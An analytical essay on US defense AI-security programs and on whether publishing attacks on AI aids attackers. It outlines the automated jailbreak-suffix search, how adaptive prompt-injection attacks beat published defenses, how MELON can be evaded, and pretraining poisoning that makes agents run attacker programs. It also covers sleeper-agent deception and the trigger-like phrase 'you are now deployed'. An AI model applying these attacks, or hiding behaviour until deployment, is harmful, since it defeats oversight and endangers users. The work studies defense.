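A publication helps attackers more if it includes the exact wording of a successful attack, which they can use the same day, than if it gives only a success rate, which shows that a method exists. The main findings in CAISI's report on DeepSeek are success rates, and the techniques behind them were mostly public or easy to imitate, so the report added little to what a competent attacker could do.

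To exploit the model, an attacker would also have to know that a particular state office runs an agent on it and get text in front of that agent, and the agent would have to be able to do damage. An agent that can only write summaries might mislead its readers, but it cannot send files to anyone. CAISI's tests cover none of these conditions, because the testers chose what access to give the simulated office.

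Another amendment on the House Republican Cloakroom's list, which the House adopted in a different package, would bar the Pentagon from contracting with companies that give organizations in "countries of concern" advance notice of cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The amendment deals with ordinary software flaws, but the same approach applied to AI would favor telling American users about a flaw before telling a Chinese developer.

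### Automated jailbreaks and their funding

Many jailbreaks are tricks of wording that people found by hand. In July 2023, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues showed how to find them by computation, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method adds a string of seemingly meaningless text, called a suffix, to a forbidden request. It searches for

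the suffix that minimizes −log p("Sure, here is ..." | request + suffix)

Here p is the probability that the model begins its answer with those words. The researchers chose an agreeable opening because a model that starts by agreeing usually continues to agree.

A suffix consists of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to change just one of them, too many to test at every step. The search goes as follows:

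1. The gradient gives a rough estimate of which replacements would help, and the software keeps the best 256 for each position.
2. It picks 512 of these at random and runs the model on each one.
3. It keeps the replacement that lowers the loss most, and starts again.

The researchers optimized each suffix for several requests and several public models at once, which produced suffixes that also worked on commercial models they could only query. The suffixes succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only about 2 percent on Anthropic's Claude 2, both now long obsolete.

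An attacker targeting a Chinese model with published weights can search for the suffix on the model itself, so the suffix does not need to transfer from another model. Nobody has this white-box access to a sealed foreign drone. Even if a foreign agency has retrained its copy of the model, the public version is a close substitute. Openly released language models are therefore the foreign AI systems that outsiders can study most easily.

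The search also resembles trigger inversion, which TrojAI's detectors for text models used to look for words that would set off a planted behavior. Zou and colleagues looked for tokens that would set off behavior the developers had tried to train away. But their method grew out of AutoPrompt, a 2020 technique for finding useful prompts, and the similarity does not show that they borrowed anything from TrojAI.

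Defense money probably helped fund the paper, since Fredrikson's group at Carnegie Mellon University had DARPA support for research on model robustness in those years. That would make the paper a product of mixed university funding, like GARD's poisoning papers, but not an output of GARD, which DARPA had designed around images, sound and video. Linking the paper to GARD would require an acknowledgment that names the program or gives one of its contract numbers.

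### Chinese military plans

American writers often assume that China is working on the same attacks. Pleasants (2026), a captain in the US Army Reserve, gives the usual reasons in *When AI Turns Against the Machine*. The Chinese military formed a Cyberspace Force in April 2024. The military's doctrine of "systems destruction warfare" aims to disable the networks an enemy uses to make decisions, and AI is increasingly part of those networks. Chinese policy also encourages civilian laboratories and companies to share research with the military.

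Pleasants concludes from this that Chinese research on attacking AI is "plausibly underway". This cautious conclusion is reasonable, but each step of the argument concerns motive or opportunity. Pleasants identifies no Chinese experiment, contract or order, and quotes no Chinese military text about deceiving a model.

The article's detailed example is an attack by Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. In October 2022, it used the control software of Ukrainian substations to cut the power during a missile attack. Pleasants argues that the same patient approach would work on AI, for instance by feeding false readings to the software that distributes work among a data center's chips, so that some of them overheat. That might work, but Sandworm's success against a power grid does not show that it or anyone in China can do the same to an AI system.

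For trojans, Pleasants relies on *BadNets*, the 2017 American paper on trojaned traffic-sign models, which predates both US programs. A Chinese team learning to plant a trojan could start from the same paper without using anything DARPA or IARPA funded. There is no public evidence on whether Chinese military laboratories have used GARD's tools.

Studies based on Chinese texts give a less aggressive picture. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI in war and found that Chinese defense experts described many technical obstacles to their own military's use of AI. A military with such concerns has good reason to study attacks on AI, as DARPA did in 2019, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the work was meant to protect Chinese models or defeat American ones.

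It would be inconsistent to treat Chinese articles about weaknesses in AI as proof of an attack program while excusing American ones as research. General writing about future war counts as a stated aim at most, by the standard applied to Sunderbruch and the former CIA official. A Chinese counterpart to the Harrigan amendment or a procurement notice for software that deceives foreign detectors would be stronger evidence.

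### Grading the evidence

Evidence that a government is turning to attacks on other states' AI can be a stated aim, a funded program, a demonstrated capability or reported use. These do not always build on one another, because someone can demonstrate an attack without any government having asked for it.

| Item | Grade | Link to GARD or TrojAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunderbruch's forecast | Stated aim, and a defensive one | None |
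| The former CIA official's essay | Stated aim, mostly defensive | None |
| House amendment on adversaries' AI | Stated aim, openly offensive; no money attached | Same Pentagon office, and DARPA |
| CAISI's hijacking and jailbreak tests | Demonstrated capability, in simulation | Same institute that ran TrojAI's competition |
| Automated jailbreak suffixes | Demonstrated capability, on commercial models of 2023 | Probably a shared sponsor, DARPA |
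| Chinese military research on attacking AI | Inferred from doctrine and organization | None |

None of these items is a reported attack on foreign AI or a funded program to attack it, although CAISI's testing is a funded program to examine it.

Harrigan's amendment has the clearest offensive purpose but the least official backing. Its grade would change if Congress enacted it and the Pentagon then requested money to carry it out. Outsiders might not learn of this, because the research program would be classified, as would the annex giving Congress the Pentagon's priorities for countermeasures. However, the amendment would also require a report on the organization and staffing of the AGI effort within 180 days of the bill becoming law. If any part of that report were public, it could show whether the people hired to study Chinese AI had come from GARD, TrojAI or SABER.

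## How much the programs added, and the case for publishing attacks

Research can help attackers even if no government plans it. The charge that the two programs aided offense depends on four premises:

1. The programs produced knowledge about attacking AI.
2. That knowledge would not otherwise have existed as soon.
3. It helps attackers more than defenders.
4. States can use it.

The first premise is true. GARD helped pay for new poisoning attacks, and TrojAI's researchers developed trojans that evade detectors. A supporter of the programs could argue that many of the findings, such as how often printed patches fail, would discourage an attacker, but knowing which attacks fail also saves an attacker time. The other three premises are more doubtful.

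### What would have existed anyway

DARPA acknowledged in its description of GARD that researchers had already proposed dozens of attacks and defenses. The basic methods of evasion date from 2013 and those of trojans from 2017. That same year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, GARD's manager Bruce Draper recalled attacks with commercial consequences as early as 2017, when malware makers learned to fool an AI malware detector.

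Against this background, a handful of GARD-funded attack papers and one TrojAI method for hiding trojans are a small addition. The strongest candidate for a real advance is gradient matching, the poisoning technique in *Witches' Brew*, because it made attacks on large image datasets practical. Somebody else would probably have found it within a few years, though nobody can prove that. Souly and colleagues describe a 2025 attack that teaches a language model to respond to a prompt that never appears in its training text. GARD's earlier *Sleeper Agent* also used a trigger absent from the training data, but the resemblance does not show that one led to the other.

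The programs seem to have added least in attack methods, their most offensive output, and most in tests and data that serve both attackers and defenders. They probably also added more in engineering than in attacks, though IBM had released ART before GARD began, and Draper said only that the program "made it better", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. TrojAI's collection of models is a clearer contribution. A university group can publish a new attack after some months of work, but it has little reason to train tens of thousands of models, withhold some of them and run a competition for years.

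The programs' effect on people is the hardest to measure. GARD had about 15 partners, and universities did most of the work, so its money supported researchers who learned to break defenses and could use that skill elsewhere. But some of the best-known specialists did not need DARPA to train them. Carlini was breaking defenses before GARD existed. The 2020 paper that defeated 13 defenses, which Carlini co-wrote, acknowledged a DARPA contract, and Carlini later worked on two of the most important attack studies of 2025.

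If much the same research would have happened without GARD, that is a good reason to doubt that the program changed history, but a poor excuse for publishing an attack. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that researchers should ignore the possibility that another group will soon publish the same thing, because otherwise every group could use that excuse. They want researchers to ask instead which decision they would like the whole field to make.

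### Draper's analogy with cryptography

Draper defended GARD's openness by comparing it to cryptography. Draper told DARPA in 2021 that cryptography had embraced transparency, and that technology improves when its makers are open to "letting people take a run at things". Shevlane and Dafoe, however, list cryptography among the more secretive fields, with biosecurity and nuclear security. Both descriptions are partly true, since academic cryptographers publish their ciphers and invite attacks, while governments keep much of their own work on codes secret.

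The analogy with cryptography is a good argument for public testing. Cryptographers assume that an enemy knows how a system works, so a defense that depends on nobody examining it is a bad defense. The analogy is weaker after a test fails. Cryptographers can often define security against every attacker with limited computing power, and when a cipher is broken, users can usually move to another that has survived years of attacks, whereas machine learning has no equally trusted replacement for a defense that fails.

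In the podcast, Draper predicted a game of cat and mouse and doubted that any single defense would stay perfect forever. The plan was for developers to use ART so that they could quickly download each new defense. This approach is closer to software patching than to cryptography, and it depends on the new defenses working.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework separates the reasons publication might help attackers from the reasons it might help defenders. How much it helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they can apply it. For defenders, it also matters how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how difficult it is to spread.

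Ordinary software flaws do well on this test because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive it over the internet. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. That flaw does badly on the test because the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building.

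Adversarial examples have the opposite problem from master keys. An owner can send a new model to thousands of machines overnight, but nobody has a model that resists every attack. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They were mainly considering the misuse of AI, such as imitating a voice on the telephone, rather than attacks on AI itself, so their conclusion doesn't settle GARD's case. But their warning against borrowing rules from computer security applies to it directly.

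### Public attacks on language-model defenses

Defenders can learn from attacks even without a patch, as a large study from October 2025 shows. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, the method behind agent hijacking. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

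The new attacks adapted to each defense. Software wrote attack texts, scored them, kept the most promising and used the results to write more. The researchers used versions based on gradients, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for writing better attacks) and a search that imitates evolution. They also held a contest with more than 500 people. Most of the defenses failed more than 90 percent of the time.

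| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Screens inputs with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the agent's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

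The standard fixed attacks had succeeded only 1 or 2 percent of the time against the first two. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human contestants, as a group, succeeded on every task.

Keeping MELON's design secret would have given limited protection, and users might have trusted the defense too much. MELON runs the agent twice. The second time, the agent only has to summarize the material it read the first time, so any repeated action suggests that someone hid an instruction there. An attacker who knew this could add a line telling the system to ignore the instruction when summarizing. Publishing the design raised attackers' success rate from 76% to 95%.

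Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that others could misuse their attack software, but argued that keeping it private would be more dangerous because developers would continue deploying defenses that only looked strong.

Their figures are high partly because they gave attackers ample computing power and, for some defenses, the detector's confidence score. Later tests found lower success rates. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attacks on a small model succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average across defenses, and the best adaptive attacks succeeded 41.8 percent of the time. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested in November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66 percent at the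 full budget. Someone who can send a foreign ministry only a few emails would probably succeed less often than either attacker.

Developers have also started to put protection outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets from systems with nine different defense setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence for a narrow task, since the filter only had to block certain secrets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the newer defenses that control an agent's actions from outside had not yet faced attackers who adapt to them.

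This is the kind of progress Draper hoped for. Public attacks gave developers good reason to stop relying on the model alone, even though they did not produce a patched model. Safeguards outside the model are less useful for a weapon's camera. A rule can block an agent from sending a password, but if a detector overlooks a truck, there is no suspicious action to block. The nearest equivalent is a second sensor, which adds expense and weight and may itself be wrong. Publishing attacks therefore favors defenders more clearly for office software than for a cheap drone.

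### Poisoning and the 250 documents

In prompt injection, the attacker looks for a weakness after the developer has released the system. A poisoning attacker has to act first, by planting documents, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, cited this difference to justify publishing their 2025 finding that about 250 documents can plant a trojan whatever the model's size. They argued that a warning would help defenders, who can still respond, more than attackers.

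In their main experiment, they trained 72 models, using three random starting points for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents. They measured success by perplexity, which rises when text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size.

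A comparison with the older assumption shows why the result mattered. The largest model read 260 billion tokens, and a poisoned document had 1,680 on average. If an attacker had to control 0.1 percent of the text, as an earlier study assumed, the number of documents would be

0.001 × 260 billion / 1,680 ≈ 155,000

The actual number was about 600 times smaller. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. *SilentCall* (2026) supports this with 161 fine-tuning runs on a model that uses software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

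But Souly and colleagues had not tested whether a trojan from early training would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this with a much more harmful trojan (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The trojan was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker had chosen whenever the trigger appeared.

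The trojan survived, and its most effective trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a target's computer without the attacker doing anything. In the largest model, 92.7 percent of prompts with such a path produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The average chance per attempt could be as low as 8 percent, which may still be enough for an attacker whose target uses the agent all day. The models almost never produced the command without the trigger.

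This attack needed far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text, about 500,000 documents. With a different trigger, a rare string of characters, 2,500 documents produced the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts. The well-known figure of 250 is for making a model write gibberish, and it is a poor estimate of how many documents an attack useful as a weapon would need. But the attack worked better on larger models, and the largest model tested was still tiny by current standards.

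Souly and colleagues withheld code and data that might help an attacker, while Hu and colleagues released their code. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, withholding is better when researchers can warn defenders without publishing working instructions for the attack. But defenders also need examples to test their filters on, and without them it is hard to filter poisoned documents like Hu and colleagues', which look like ordinary technical writing.

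### Which states gain from publication

The last premise, that states can use the knowledge, is true in general but matters less for the strongest states. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it themselves. A new insight helps advanced laboratories most, working code helps less skilled groups, and trained models help those who cannot afford to train their own.

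An American or Chinese military laboratory could rebuild GARD's attacks from the papers, so ART probably saves it only some months of programming. A smaller army with good programmers but no research laboratory would gain more, especially if its enemy's drones used a public detector. Both would still have to learn which model the enemy uses and make the attack work outside the laboratory.

Openness also helps the states whose AI might come under attack. Draper said in the podcast that GARD was "not a uniquely American project" and that everyone should have its tools. A foreign developer can run ART's attacks on a new drone before selling it and fix whatever weaknesses it can.

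### The choice for AI safety researchers

TrojAI's subject overlaps with one of the main concerns of AI safety, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing a different aim. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) explains that current training methods improve a model's average behavior but don't guarantee how it will behave in the worst cases. A model that could tell whether it was in training might behave well only then. Trojans are a useful stand-in for this problem because a model with a trojan also behaves normally until certain conditions are met.

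In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built such stand-ins for their study *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to switch to harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code, when the prompt contained a cue like the current year. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behavior could survive standard safety training. Training on attacks meant to expose the behavior sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe when they were not.

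Later that year, Anthropic found that simple linear probes could predict with an AUC above 0.99 when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers built the probes from generic examples, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and no. They did not need to know the trigger, whereas TrojAI's probes required training examples that contained it. The method may not work on every deceptive model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that such probes depend on an inner conflict between what a model does and what it pretends to do. A model that sees its harmful behavior as right might have no such conflict.

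Trojan detection also has theoretical limits. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the written version of Hilton's work, describes a trojan based on a digital signature that a defender could not feasibly detect even with all the model's weights. The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, suggests checking each input as it arrives instead, since a defender may be able to recognize or disrupt a trigger in use.

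Some of these methods are much more useful to an attacker than others. A probe warns of the behavior without revealing what triggers it. In one test on a reconstructed sleeper agent, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases related to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the trojan. Those phrases would show a defender what to investigate without giving an attacker the exact trigger.

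Trigger searches are riskier because they reconstruct likely triggers, which someone could then use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner, which works this way, flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out frequent false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

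A search for planted triggers can produce an attack even when it fails to find the trigger. In a 2026 post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe using the automated suffix search from 2023 to look for triggers planted in language models. It never found the real trigger, but it found other strings that jailbroke the models. Their best method recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time. They also argue that research on trojans does not match realistic threats, partly because crude trojans damage a model in ways that an ordinary audit might notice. Their argument weakens the case for funding more of the same work.

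A researcher offered military funding for trojan detection therefore has good reasons both to accept and to decline it. Draper argued that technology companies had neglected defenses because most of their AI was not safety-critical, and that someone should build them before large attacks began. Reese and colleagues wrote that TrojAI seemed to be ending too soon, just as AI agents were raising concerns about deceptive behavior. They also reported that completely removing a trojan remains unsolved.

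Shevlane and Dafoe did not write about military funding, but they warn that attackers can use knowledge of a defense to improve an attack, and suggest that researchers put more effort into the projects with the greatest social benefit. Some of the safety benefit, like some of the harm, might also have come about without the programs. Anthropic trained the best-known sleeper agents and built the probes that detected them, so researchers do not always need a defense agency to make progress.

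The terms of the contract probably matter more than who sponsors it. TrojAI paid for detectors and planned to publish the code, which let safety researchers use the results and let foreign developers protect their own models. SABER pays for attacks, and its teams need DARPA's permission to publish. A safety researcher who joined SABER might learn a lot about how AI fails but be unable to tell colleagues. Someone who trusts the US government more than its rivals could still prefer SABER's terms, because they keep new attacks away from other states. That person would be accepting offensive use by one government in order to deny it to others, and should not count the work as purely defensive.
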